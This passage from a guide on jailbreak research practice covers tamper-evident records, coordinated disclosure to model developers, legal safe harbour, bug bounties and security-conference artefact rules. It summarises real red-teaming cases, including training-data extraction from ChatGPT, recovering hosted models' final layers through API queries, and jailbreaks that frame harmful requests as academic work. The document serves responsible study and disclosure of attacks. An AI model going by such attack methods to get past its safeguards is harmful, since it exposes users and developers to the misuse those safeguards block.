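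By that standard, the MLCommons benchmark has had little independent review. Maple and colleagues report that one member organisation has examined the attack implementations, but they do not mention an outside review of the responses or scores. Employees of several technology companies, including Google DeepMind, co-wrote the paper, and two of the eight systems are Google models. Nothing suggests that this overlap affected the results, but it is a good reason to involve an auditor from outside the consortium.

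An auditor would probably need to relabel only a few hundred responses from each condition to establish whether the judge's false alarms explain the gap. The report should state which files the auditor saw, how the sample was chosen, who paid for the audit, and whether MLCommons could have blocked an unfavourable conclusion.

### Committing to a withheld file

Readers also need to know that the files an auditor later sees are the ones used for the published result. A cryptographic commitment lets authors prove this without revealing the files before the audit.

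1. The authors put the withheld files into a single archive, F, and stop editing it.
2. They generate a long random value, r, for example 256 random bits.
3. They join r and F and compute a hash of the two together:

   c = SHA-256(r ‖ F)

4. They publish c in the paper or in a repository that records the date, and keep r and F secret.
5. Later they reveal r and F, either to everyone or only to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the answer is c, the archive has not changed.

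The random value prevents guessing. Suppose F were an alphabetical list of twelve attacks from a public catalogue of 100. There are about 10¹⁵ such lists, and a fast graphics card could hash them all in roughly a day to find the match. Adding 256 unknown random bits makes this search infeasible. The authors also cannot, for practical purposes, find a different archive that gives the same hash.

Authors can make a separate commitment for each test case, each with its own random value. An auditor can then choose cases at random and ask the authors to reveal only those. If the authors had falsified 10 of 100 records, an auditor who could recognise a false record on sight would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 20.

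Like the deposited hashes described earlier, a commitment proves that a file is unchanged, not that the result is true. The authors could make several commitments and later mention only the most convenient one, unless the paper states which one counts. A commitment made before the experiment is more informative because it stops the authors from swapping difficult test cases for easier ones after seeing the results. If they lose r or F, or refuse to reveal them, the published hash is useless.

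The lists of hashes promised in *Fool's Gold* would partly serve this purpose. The MLCommons paper mentions timestamped submissions as one way to support later checks, but it publishes no hash of its withheld prompts or responses. Publishing one would take almost no effort and would not help attackers.

### Signed records of an experiment

Keita and Homan want conferences to go further and require proof that the reported numbers came from a real run. They call this goal "experiment nonrepudiation", meaning that authors cannot alter or deny the record of what their program produced. The recording software must not change the experiment or read the data. Someone other than the author must hold the signing key, and anyone must be able to verify the signature.

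Keita and Homan have built a tool for this, K-Veritas. The researcher puts the tool's command in front of the one that starts the experiment. K-Veritas then saves the program's output, hashes the source files, and measures processor, memory and graphics card use every second. At the end it hashes the whole record and sends only that hash to an outside service, which signs it. One public record covers a small language model that trained for two hours and 23 minutes. The researcher withheld 50 data files, but the signed record includes their hashes. Researchers could handle withheld jailbreak prompts in the same way.

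The signature makes later edits to the record detectable. It also makes selective reporting harder, because the record includes a count of failed and interrupted runs, although this count omits runs made without K-Veritas. Someone who controls the computer's operating system can still feed K-Veritas false information, and a script could do heavy but pointless computation and then print invented numbers. Keita and Homan argue, however, that faking a run convincingly takes much more work than typing false figures into a table.

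They acknowledge that a signed record does not make an experiment well designed. A jailbreak benchmark with an unreliable judge would still receive a valid signature for its scores. They propose that conferences make such records optional at first, then expected and finally compulsory, which they think would take three to eight years. Since they developed the tool, an independent test of its security would be a sensible first step.

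The method suits open-weight models best, because the target runs on the computer that K-Veritas observes. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so K-Veritas can record what the researcher's program printed, but it can't prove that the text came from GPT-6 Astra and not from a file of invented responses. To make that provable, the provider would have to sign each response together with the model's name and the time.

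## Notifying developers and timing publication

The developer of the target model is often the first outsider to receive the files that authors withhold from the public. Coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, means telling the developer about a flaw before everyone else and agreeing with them when to publish it.

### How software companies handle a reported flaw

The process that OpenAI (2025) describes for security flaws in its own products is typical:

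1. A researcher reports the flaw privately.
2. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within three business days.
3. Its security team confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and works on a fix. Meanwhile, both sides keep the details confidential.
4. Once a fix or a sufficient mitigation is in place, OpenAI and the researcher agree when to publish. OpenAI may also give the flaw a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

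Many researchers set a deadline, usually 90 days, so that a slow company cannot keep a flaw secret indefinitely. OpenAI's process for handling flaws reported to it has no deadline. OpenAI doesn't commit to fixed dates when it finds flaws in other people's software either, but its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lists reasons for publishing without the vendor's consent, including attacks already under way, a vendor that does not respond and a vendor that has not acted diligently. Researchers who report flaws to OpenAI could reasonably claim the same exceptions.

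Some machine learning flaws fit this process well. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found flaws in programs that open model files. The researchers reported each flaw to the program's maintainers, helped design and test the fixes, and withheld the dangerous details until an agreed date. Users get the fix by installing the update.

### Where models differ

A weakness in a model may have no complete fix. The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes a vulnerability, a flaw in the system, from an exploit, an attack that uses it. A filter can block one exploit without fixing the vulnerability, so researchers who promise to wait for a full fix before publishing may never publish.

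One attack may also work on several companies' models. Anthropic, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected organisation. Flaws that affect everyone are often reported to only one company, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), which introduces FLARE-AI, a tool meant to send one report to many developers. FLARE-AI is still a demonstration that delivers reports to a few organisations, so researchers should keep writing to each developer themselves.

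The developer of an open-weight model can warn users and improve the next release, and companies that host the model can add filters. But delaying publication by 90 days does not fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

The developer of a hosted model may change it within days of receiving a report, which can also remove the version that other researchers need. With an ordinary program, the finder can keep the old version and demonstrate the flaw years later. Unless the danger is urgent, authors should finish their main measurements and save reference responses before reporting a flaw in a hosted model. They may also need permission to involve a second team while they wait to publish. For security flaws, Anthropic asks finders not to tell any third party until Anthropic has given written notice.

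### Three attacks and what happened to them

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) made ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 examples for about $200 in queries. A team member noticed odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, but the team did not understand it until 31 July, when they matched the output to a public data set. They sent a draft to OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also sent drafts to the creators of the open models in the study.

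The trick was only partly secret, because several other people had found it independently in early August. One had posted about it publicly without realising that the output was training data.

When a journalist tried the attack after publication, ChatGPT refused the request, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. OpenAI had patched the exploit, but the blog post had warned that such a patch would not remove the training data the model had memorised. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that recover such data, and a filter against one would not necessarily stop the other.

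The second case had a more complete fix. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that used ordinary API queries to work out the final layer of some hosted models and their width, the number of values a model uses internally to represent each token. A blog post of the same name (2024) gives the dates. The team built a working attack in November 2023 and notified the affected services in December. They also told several services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant worked there. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out that month. The changes limited queries that combine two API options, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible.

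OpenAI approved the extraction in advance and later confirmed that Carlini and colleagues had found the correct width for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team then deleted the data. Under the disclosure agreement, the paper omits the width, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's confirmation. They can still test the method on open models. In five of the six that the team tried, the attack gave the width exactly or missed it by one.

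*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) was harder to disclose. The team emailed a jailbreak report to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but received no meaningful feedback. They then wrote to researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. One replied and promised to circulate a detailed report on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. OpenAI's support staff thanked the team and forwarded the findings.

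The team found no other route for reporting jailbreaks to Anthropic. By 7 May, however, the company's bounty policy on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, listed a different address for reporting jailbreaks. Outsiders can't reasonably be expected to know which address works. Anthropic has since retired its Sonnet 4.5 snapshot, so nobody can now use the company's API to check whether a fix arrived.

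### When the kind of attack is already public

Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any of the three companies whose models the ADVERSA study had jailbroken. The successful prompts used a well-known strategy, presenting harmful requests as academic or professional work, so the study had found "no novel technical vulnerability". This is a reasonable argument against a 90-day wait, because secrecy cannot protect anyone from a method already in the literature.

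The fact that a strategy is already known is a weaker argument against sending a report at all, because a developer may know about the strategy without knowing that its current model is vulnerable to a particular version of it. In ADVERSA, three of the four successful attacks worked on the first attempt and received the highest score from all three judges. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. The fix may block only the exploit and leave the underlying vulnerability in place, but it still has some value.

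If the exact wording of the prompts was dangerous enough for Owiredu-Ashley to withhold from the paper, it is probably useful to the developers too. Owiredu-Ashley could have sent each company its own model's conversations on the day of publication. This would have taken perhaps an hour and would not have delayed publication.

A report to developers is worth sending if the prompt is new, if it works on a model that people thought was safe, or if it shows that an announced fix has failed. Reporting that a prompt from a public archive gave the expected result adds little.

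### From discovery to publication

Researchers should first check whether the finding is new, searching forums and social media as well as academic papers. The ChatGPT case shows that a trick can be public before anyone understands its consequences. They should also try the same task on weaker models. In June 2026, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a reported jailbreak led to export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to suspend access worldwide because it could not verify users' nationality. It then found in its own tests that several less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same task. If that newsletter's account is right, including this comparison in the first report would have made the danger easier to judge.

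Researchers need to list the parties affected by the attack. Running a few of the attack prompts on other leading models is usually enough to identify the main developers to notify. Companies that host an open-weight model or build products on it may also need a report.

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The figure was only 8% among companies that provide models, so the developer of a well-known model will probably have one. But the channel may not accept reports of jailbreaks. Of the eleven vendors that mentioned jailbreaks, only three treated them as eligible. Google excluded them on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

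The report should contain everything the developer needs to repeat the attack:

- the exact target, settings and dates, as in the example records given earlier
- the prompts, the complete responses and any request identifiers
- the steps or script for running the attack
- the number of successes and attempts, and how the authors judged them
- the other developers who have received a report
- the date on which the authors intend to publish

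*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) reports sending affected providers structured records of the prompts and responses, with experiment identifiers. The researchers also keep a restricted archive of full transcripts, which providers can use to check whether later versions reintroduce the weakness. They offer reviewers and providers a cryptographic commitment to this archive.

Stating the number of attempts is important because five vendors in the survey by Piao and colleagues excluded some AI flaws as not reproducible. OpenAI's safety bounty requires an attack that hijacks a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time. Seven successes in ten attempts are not enough to establish this, because by the interval method described earlier the true rate could be from 40% to 89%. With 28 successes in 40 attempts, also 70%, the interval is 55% to 82%, which is entirely above the threshold.

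If the developer does not suggest a publication date, 90 days is a sensible default. Authors can shorten it if people are already using the attack, or extend it once if the developer is making progress and names a new date. If several developers are involved, a single date is best, because publication by one team or company alerts everyone else. Notifying the developer on the day a paper is submitted to a conference normally leaves enough time before publication, although conferences may have their own disclosure rules. If nobody replies, authors should try another way of contacting the developer, keep dated copies of every message and publish as planned. They can still decide separately whether to release the prompts.

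Shortly before publication, they should retest the attack with the original prompts and with reworded ones, using the same judge and number of attempts. They can also ask the developer what it changed and when. The paper should then state the outcome, including any company that did not reply. Here is a fictional example:

> The authors reported the attack to Example Lab on 3 March 2026, with all 100 prompts, the responses and the logs. Example Lab replied on 5 March, reproduced the attack on 19 March and agreed to publication on 1 June. On 28 May the original prompts succeeded in 2 of 100 cases, compared with 61 in February, a drop that Example Lab attributes to a new filter. Reworded versions succeeded in 38 cases. The authors sent the same report to two other affected developers, one of which did not reply.

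The most useful number for readers is the 38, because it suggests that the filter blocks the original wording more than the weakness itself.

### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who report a flaw reveal that they tested for it, and the testing may have broken the company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much of this research, including jailbreaking. A company could close a researcher's account or sue. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. The artist received no refunds and soon spent hundreds of dollars replacing the accounts.

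Researchers who are unsure what they may publish sometimes share their findings only with close contacts, so fewer people can check the work. The evidence for this comes from informal discussions among people who do this kind of research. It leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, and it does not measure how common the problem is.

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, either through advance approval by a trusted body such as a university or through an independent appeal afterwards. One objection is that attackers would pretend to be researchers. They answer that the legal protection would depend on what people had done, so anyone who misused a model or broke the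 disclosure rules would lose it. The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbour, because a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user will go on to do.

A company's promise also cannot prevent criminal prosecution. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the department defines such research in terms of security flaws, and a jailbreak that produces hateful text, for example, may not count as one.

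OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Longpre and others continued the argument in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which calls for better ways for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also wants coordinated disclosure to cover more than security vulnerabilities.

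In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* (2026), it covers tests of model behaviour and attempts to bypass safety measures. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but the promise binds only that company. Adopting it does not widen the list of products that researchers may test.

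HackerOne advises companies not to decide on their own whether someone acted in good faith. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues criticised Anthropic and Meta for reserving that right. Anthropic's public bounty policy, posted in May 2026, still offers legal protection only to people who, in the company's "sole determination", made a good-faith effort. The policy also excludes jailbreaks from the bounty, so it is unclear whether the protection covers them.

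Researchers should read the provider's current terms before they start and save a dated copy. If the terms forbid the test, the safest solution is to get written permission, as Carlini and colleagues did from OpenAI.

### Bug bounties and the right to publish

A bug bounty pays people who report flaws. The main bounties for jailbreaks are private, and their confidentiality rules can prevent publication altogether.

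| Channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | Rules on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety email addresses | Any | No separate rules stated for jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's public form | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | None stated |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty, up to $35,000 | Universal jailbreaks on a private set of biological questions | Confidentiality agreement; no publication without consent, even after a fix |
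| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Generally none | None stated in the announcement |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program, up to $50,000 | Universal jailbreaks on a biosafety challenge | Confidentiality agreement; terms not in the announcement |

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Anyone can report one through Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, but only approved applicants can join the company's paid programme. OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from the public safety bounty it launched in March, but said it ran occasional private campaigns. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biological campaign a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward.

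The terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* are particularly restrictive. Participants need permission to reveal any jailbreak, the test questions, details of the safeguards or information about the models they tested. Without it, a paper could not identify the model it attacked. Anthropic itself may publish the data that participants submit.

Secrecy is easy to justify for the prompts, but harder for the number of successes, the dates and the model version. Anthropic's ordinary disclosure policy is more permissive. Under it, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish security vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing and wait for written notice, which it sets no deadline for giving.

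Researchers who intend to publish should report attacks through an email address or public form that requires no confidentiality agreement, even if this means giving up a bounty. Anyone who prefers the bounty should get written permission to publish the basic results before signing the agreement. This is especially important for someone who has already found a jailbreak, because submitting it to the bounty programme could bring the earlier work under the same restrictions.

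## Meeting conference rules on artefacts

Researchers who have agreed a publication date with a developer must still follow the rules of the conference that reviews their paper. The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, ACM CCS (the Conference on Computer and Communications Security), NDSS (the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium) and IEEE S&P (the Symposium on Security and Privacy). All four offer artefact evaluation, in which a committee checks whether a paper's artefacts are available, run and yield the reported results. Their other rules differ, so an attack paper that complies with one conference's rules may break another's.

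### What the evaluation committee checks

Olszewski (2024) dates the first artefact evaluations at security conferences to 2017, at the smaller WiSec and ACSAC. USENIX Security followed in 2020 and CCS in 2023. The evaluation committee is separate from the reviewers who accept or reject papers. NDSS expects its committee to consist mainly of experienced graduate students and postdocs, who spend about 10 to 15 hours on each review (*Call for AEC Members*).

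Authors choose which badges to apply for. The table follows IEEE S&P's definitions for 2027, and other security conferences use similar ones.

| Badge | What a committee member does | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Opens the archive and confirms that it is public and permanent | Whether anything in it runs |
| Functional | Follows the instructions on another machine, looks for missing components and runs the scripts | Whether the output supports the paper |
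| Reproduced | Runs the experiments and compares the results with the paper's main claims, within a tolerance | Whether the authors measured the right thing |

A GitHub link is not enough for the first badge, because the owner can change or delete the repository. USENIX Security's *Badges* recommends Zenodo and accepts similar archives.

For the third badge, the committee can accept a smaller version of a long experiment. This saves time but weakens the check. If an attack succeeds in 12 of 20 cases in the smaller run, the 95% Wilson interval is 39% to 78%. This confirms that the attack often works, but it is consistent with published rates as different as 45% and 75%.

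The committee also runs the authors' own judge. If the judge counts harmless responses as successes, the committee will reproduce the inflated success rate and award the badge. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, points out that a standard evaluation can't show that a result has been replicated, because the committee works with the authors' files.

A provider may also shut down a hosted model before the committee starts evaluating an attack on it. Authors who submitted to USENIX Security on 5 February 2026 had until 18 June to apply for the second and third badges. Google shut down `gemini-2.0-flash` on 1 June, so no committee member could have rerun an attack on that model, even with carefully packaged code.

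According to *Results*, a page on the secartifacts website, which collects artefact evaluation outcomes, the NDSS 2026 committee evaluated 114 artefacts, found 112 available and 97 functional, and reproduced the results of 70 (61%). For IEEE S&P 2026, the same page lists 56 artefacts as available, 46 as functional and 37 as reproduced. Some artefacts may lack the reproduced badge only because their authors did not apply for it.

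### How USENIX Security's rules changed

USENIX Security has changed its policy in each of its last three editions, so copying the approach of an older paper is risky.

For the 2025 edition, USENIX required authors to release their artefacts, which for an attack paper include code and prompts, or give a detailed reason for withholding them. The committee checked whether the artefacts for every accepted paper were available. USENIX could reject a paper that broke the policy, and could bar authors from future submissions if they failed to release what they had promised. But the files were due only after acceptance, so reviewers might accept a reported success rate without having seen any of the model's responses.

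USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) closed this gap by requiring artefacts at submission. Authors could withhold some "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed" if they explained this in an appendix. The exception suits attacks on hosted models. For an open-weight model, authors would have to argue that the exception lasts indefinitely, and reviewers could reasonably disagree.

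Under USENIX's separate call for artefacts, if reviewers were not convinced by authors' reasons for withholding files, the authors had to provide the files or lose their paper's place at the conference. Authors could put sensitive material in a restricted archive, but USENIX would withdraw its acceptance if they restricted anything else. A team with dangerous prompts therefore still had to publish its scoring code. The committee also compared the final archive with the anonymous one that reviewers had seen, which made it harder to swap files after acceptance.

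USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, a short summary of the rules, warns of immediate rejection for failing to share artefacts publicly and lists no exceptions. Authors should rely on the full call for papers instead.

The 2026 edition also expected authors to report vulnerabilities as soon as they discovered them. USENIX warned that it might reject papers whose authors had not done so before submission, unless they had a convincing ethical argument that waiting was better for users or for people in general. This conflicts with the advice to finish the main measurements before notifying the provider of a hosted model. A team could probably defend a delay of a few days to record evidence that will help to test the fix, but probably not one of several months to improve the experiment.

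Papers on machine learning security also needed a threat model that described the attacker, the parts of the system exposed to attack, and how general and practical the attack was. It would be hard to show that an attack was general or practical with a collection of prompts that worked once on one chatbot.

#### The 2027 edition

The main change for attack papers is that authors can now show reviewers files that will stay private. Under the 2026 rules, acceptance depended on the continued public availability of any artefact supplied at submission. Read literally, this committed authors to publishing any prompt they showed reviewers, although the call for artefacts softened the rule by allowing restricted archives. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) asks authors to submit everything they can and mark what will stay private. It accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason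 for keeping an artefact private, and only the assigned reviewers may use the files. Reviewers can therefore read the responses and check the judge's labels before accepting the result.

Authors get three extra days after the paper deadline to upload and anonymise their artefacts, but they can't change the paper during that time. If they find a scoring error while preparing the files, reviewers will still see the wrong number in the paper. The safest course is to build the archive first and calculate the paper's numbers from it.

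The ethics appendix is now optional but strongly encouraged, and leaving it out of an attack paper would be a mistake. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission, and USENIX says it will reserve most of its effort for work with new or substantial risks, which would probably include a jailbreak of a widely used model. The 2027 call has no detailed disclosure rule of its own but refers authors to the 2026 guidelines, so prompt reporting is still the best policy.

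USENIX also dropped its category for replication papers, without giving a reason in the call. A team that repeated a published jailbreak and got a much lower success rate could submit the result as a replication in 2026, but in 2027 reviewers will judge the same paper on its originality. A study like that of Tramèr and colleagues would probably still qualify because it contained new attacks, but a careful, unsuccessful attempt to repeat one attack probably would not. The team could include the result in a "systematization of knowledge" paper, which reviews and reorganises a whole research area, but that is much more work.

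### Rules at the other conferences

The table compares the rules for 2027 where they are available. The NeurIPS row describes the checklist for 2025.

| Conference | Artefacts at submission | Withholding them | Reporting flaws to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Required, with three extra days | Authors must give a reason, and should still show reviewers the files if possible | No deadline in the call, which refers to the 2026 guidelines |
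| IEEE S&P 2027 | Strongly encouraged | No explanation required | By the rebuttal deadline at the latest |
| NDSS 2027 | Not required; release strongly encouraged after acceptance | No explanation required | Authors report high-impact flaws or discuss their plan to do so |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Required if a main contribution depends on them, with three extra days in the second cycle | Authors must give a reason, and are encouraged to supply partial or redacted versions | Follows USENIX Security's 2026 ethics policy |
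| NeurIPS 2025 | Encouraged | Authors answer "no" on a checklist and explain | No deadline in the checklist |

#### IEEE S&P and NDSS

IEEE S&P has relaxed rules on artefacts but strict rules on disclosure. The disclosure rules cover any vulnerability in a deployed system, which seems to include a jailbreak of a commercial chatbot. Authors should ideally report the flaw before submitting the paper. If they can't report it by the rebuttal deadline, when their answers to the reviewers are due, they must tell the chairs, who grant more time only in exceptional situations. Papers that present a new kind of attack must also discuss how people could use it to cause harm.

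IEEE S&P publishes a note of up to 500 words with each accepted paper on why the committee accepted it and what concerns remain. If reviewers were concerned about missing prompts, readers may learn this from the note.

The IEEE S&P committee can handle a delayed release but will not evaluate proprietary artefacts that will never become public. USENIX Security's 2026 committee, by contrast, was willing to consider private artefacts for the second and third badges. A team with prompts too dangerous to publish could therefore have had its result reproduced confidentially at USENIX Security, but might not have that option at IEEE S&P.

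NDSS evaluates artefacts only after a paper is accepted. Committee members first try the files and send the authors early questions, which helps when the only problem is a missing library. Papers that pass get a two-page appendix describing the artefact. A jailbreak paper may have more trouble reaching this evaluation, because NDSS may reject papers without review if their main contribution is to AI rather than to the security of real systems.

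#### CCS and NeurIPS

ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 resembles the USENIX policy. Every paper needs an appendix with a list of the artefacts behind its main claims, instructions for reviewers to access them and a justification for any omissions. Acceptable reasons include the danger of releasing an attack too early. If a contribution depends on a missing artefact and the reason is weak, reviewers may decide that they can't evaluate the contribution. CCS also wants attacks that generalise across models, and treats as out of scope collections of examples found by trial and error.

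NeurIPS requires authors to fill in a checklist, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question with a short justification, and rejects papers that leave it out. One question is whether the paper provides open access to its data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. Authors may answer "no", and reviewers can't reject a paper for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark.

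In another question, NeurIPS asks authors what safeguards they have put in place before releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and it suggests usage conditions, restricted access or safety filters. A collection of working jailbreaks would seem to count as such data. The question does not apply to papers that release nothing risky.

Researchers who withhold everything about an attack can therefore answer both questions honestly without giving readers any way to check the result. A third question, on reproducibility, partly makes up for this. Under its guidance, access to closed models may be limited, but other researchers should have some way to verify the results. Authors can meet that expectation with saved labels and a procedure for vetted access. But authors answer the questions themselves, and NeurIPS has no committee that runs the code of ordinary papers.

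### Showing reviewers what the public cannot see

Confidential access lets reviewers outside the team check a withheld result, but readers learn little about how thorough the check was. The reviewers stay anonymous and may not have opened the files. Acceptance does not mean that anyone relabelled the responses, as an outside auditor would. If reviewers did examine a sample, the authors could ask the chairs for permission to say so in the paper.

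Every additional copy can also leak. In January 2026, ACM CCS (2026) announced that intruders had exploited a flaw in HotCRP, its submission website, and downloaded about 500 PDF files and attachments. They did not obtain the authors' names or change any submissions. The breach came before the submission deadline, so anyone who had attached a list of working jailbreaks to one of the stolen drafts would have lost control of it before a reviewer was assigned.

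Authors can reduce this risk by keeping dangerous prompts out of the PDF and its attachments. They could put the prompts in an encrypted archive and ask the chairs to pass on the password. The archive must not track who opens it, because that could identify the reviewers.

Testing a prompt can also break confidentiality. ACM CCS forbids reviewers to upload any part of a manuscript or its artefacts to a public AI service. A reviewer who tests a confidential jailbreak on the hosted model it was written for sends it to the provider. The rule is presumably aimed at reviewers who let a chatbot write their reviews, but it makes no exception for testing an attack. Authors can avoid the problem by including the model's full responses, so that reviewers can check the scoring without sending anything to the provider.

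### Whether the rules have made artefacts easier to use

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), cited earlier, studied 744 papers that used machine learning and appeared at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Two people assessed each paper, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.83). The team found artefacts for 40% of the papers and could run 44% of those artefacts, allowing up to an hour for setup and debugging. The project took about eight person-years.

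Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in code availability before and after evaluation committees began in 2020. This is weaker evidence against the committees than it seems, because only one of the four conferences, USENIX Security, had a committee during the years studied, and participation was voluntary. They also found that artefacts that had passed evaluation worked more often than the others. The committee may have improved them, or careful authors may have been more likely to apply.

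A newer study covers far more papers in less depth. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, built a program that finds links to artefacts in PDF files and ran it on nearly 9,000 papers published at the same four conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily, though it was much more common in some subfields than in others. Changes in conference policy did not consistently coincide with an increase in sharing, but they did coincide with a clear move towards stable hosting services.

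This pattern makes sense because a committee can easily check whether a link leads to Zenodo, but an author with a plausible excuse can still withhold the files. The rising trend also makes it hard to tell what any one policy achieved. A link shows only that the authors shared something, which could be anything from a complete experiment to an empty folder.

A badge for reproduced results does not guarantee that the files will run later. For *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to run 97 artefacts that had earned this badge at two smaller conferences, ACSAC and PETS, in 2020 and a recent year. They did not contact the artefacts' creators, and generally stopped after an hour on each. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, an institute news article by Ballon (2026),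 gives the count at each stage.

| Stage | Artefacts remaining |
|---|---|
| Had a badge for reproduced results | 97 |
| Could be found and had all the essential parts | 85 |
| Needed no unusual hardware or software | 62 |
| Ran within an hour | 43 |
| Needed less than ten minutes of active work | 23 |

In the figure of 43 out of 97, or 44%, artefacts that need special equipment are counted as failures, although they might work in the right laboratory. Of the 62 that the team could reasonably test, 69% ran. In the study by Olszewski and colleagues, 44% of artefacts also ran, but the two figures should not be compared, because one study covered every artefact its team could find and the other covered only artefacts that had already passed an evaluation. Mirkovic and colleagues also did not check whether the output still matched the paper.

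Three artefacts had stopped working within four months of a committee approving them. Ballon reports that Mirkovic and Balenson propose "living artefacts" to deal with this. The published version would stay frozen, while other researchers maintained newer versions linked to it. This would suit a scoring program or a defence, but it is less attractive for jailbreak code, because volunteers who kept the attack working on each new model would also be helping attackers.

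### Code release and independent replication

The conference rules assume that released code makes research easier to check. The best-known evidence on a related question is *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), in which Edward Raff analysed attempts to rebuild the methods of 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff worked from the papers without using the authors' code, so these were replications under ACM's current definitions. The attempts succeeded for 162 papers (63.5%), and success had no statistically significant relationship with whether the authors had released code.

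The main reason is probably that Raff never used the code. Its release could have predicted success only indirectly, for example if authors who share code also tend to write clearer papers. It may also have the opposite effect, since authors who publish code can leave details out of the text, assuming readers will look them up. The two effects could cancel out. Papers were easier to reproduce when they were readable and stated their settings, and when the authors answered questions.

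Raff chose the papers over years of ordinary work, not at random, and someone with different skills might have reproduced a different set. A relationship that is not statistically significant may still exist.

Raff's result suggests that a repository can't replace a complete description of the method, but it isn't an argument against requiring code. A reader who wants to know how an attack paper arrived at its success rate needs the program that produced it, as the re-examination by Tramèr and colleagues showed.

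Authors who withhold their attack code would normally have to describe the attack more fully. If the attack is dangerous, a fuller description may defeat the purpose of withholding the code, because AI systems can now turn published jailbreak papers into working programs. In that case the full description should go to reviewers with the rest of the confidential material, and the paper should state that readers can't rebuild the attack from the text.

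### An example open-science statement

The following example statement is for a paper that withholds its prompts. The model, dates, results and hash are fictional. The statement follows the general form of the ACM CCS 2026 template, which starts with a list of all the artefacts needed to evaluate the main claims.

**Illustration: open-science statement**

> The paper's main claim is that the attack succeeded in 57 of 100 cases against `example-chat-2026-10-01`. Reviewers can check it with the two archives at the anonymous links below. Archive A will become public on acceptance, at a permanent Zenodo address. It contains the evaluation code, configuration files, test case identifiers, the judge's version and prompt, the judge's label for every attempt, and the request logs without the texts. Anyone can use it to recalculate the success rate. A demonstration runs the same code on ten harmless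 requests with an open-weight model. Archive B will stay private for now. It contains the 100 jailbreak prompts, the target's responses and the program that generated the prompts. On 18 January 2027, reworded prompts still succeeded in 41 of 100 cases. The program can produce new prompts in about three hours, so releasing it would be as risky as releasing the originals. We have encrypted Archive B, and the programme chairs have the password. The developer received the archive on 12 November 2026. We will repeat the test on 1 September 2027, on this model or its successor and on four other current models, and add the results to Archive A. We will then decide whether to release Archive B and publish our reasons. Until then, a university library, unnamed here to keep this submission anonymous, will answer requests from researchers within 30 days, using published criteria. The SHA-256 commitment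 to Archive B is `b27d…90ce`.

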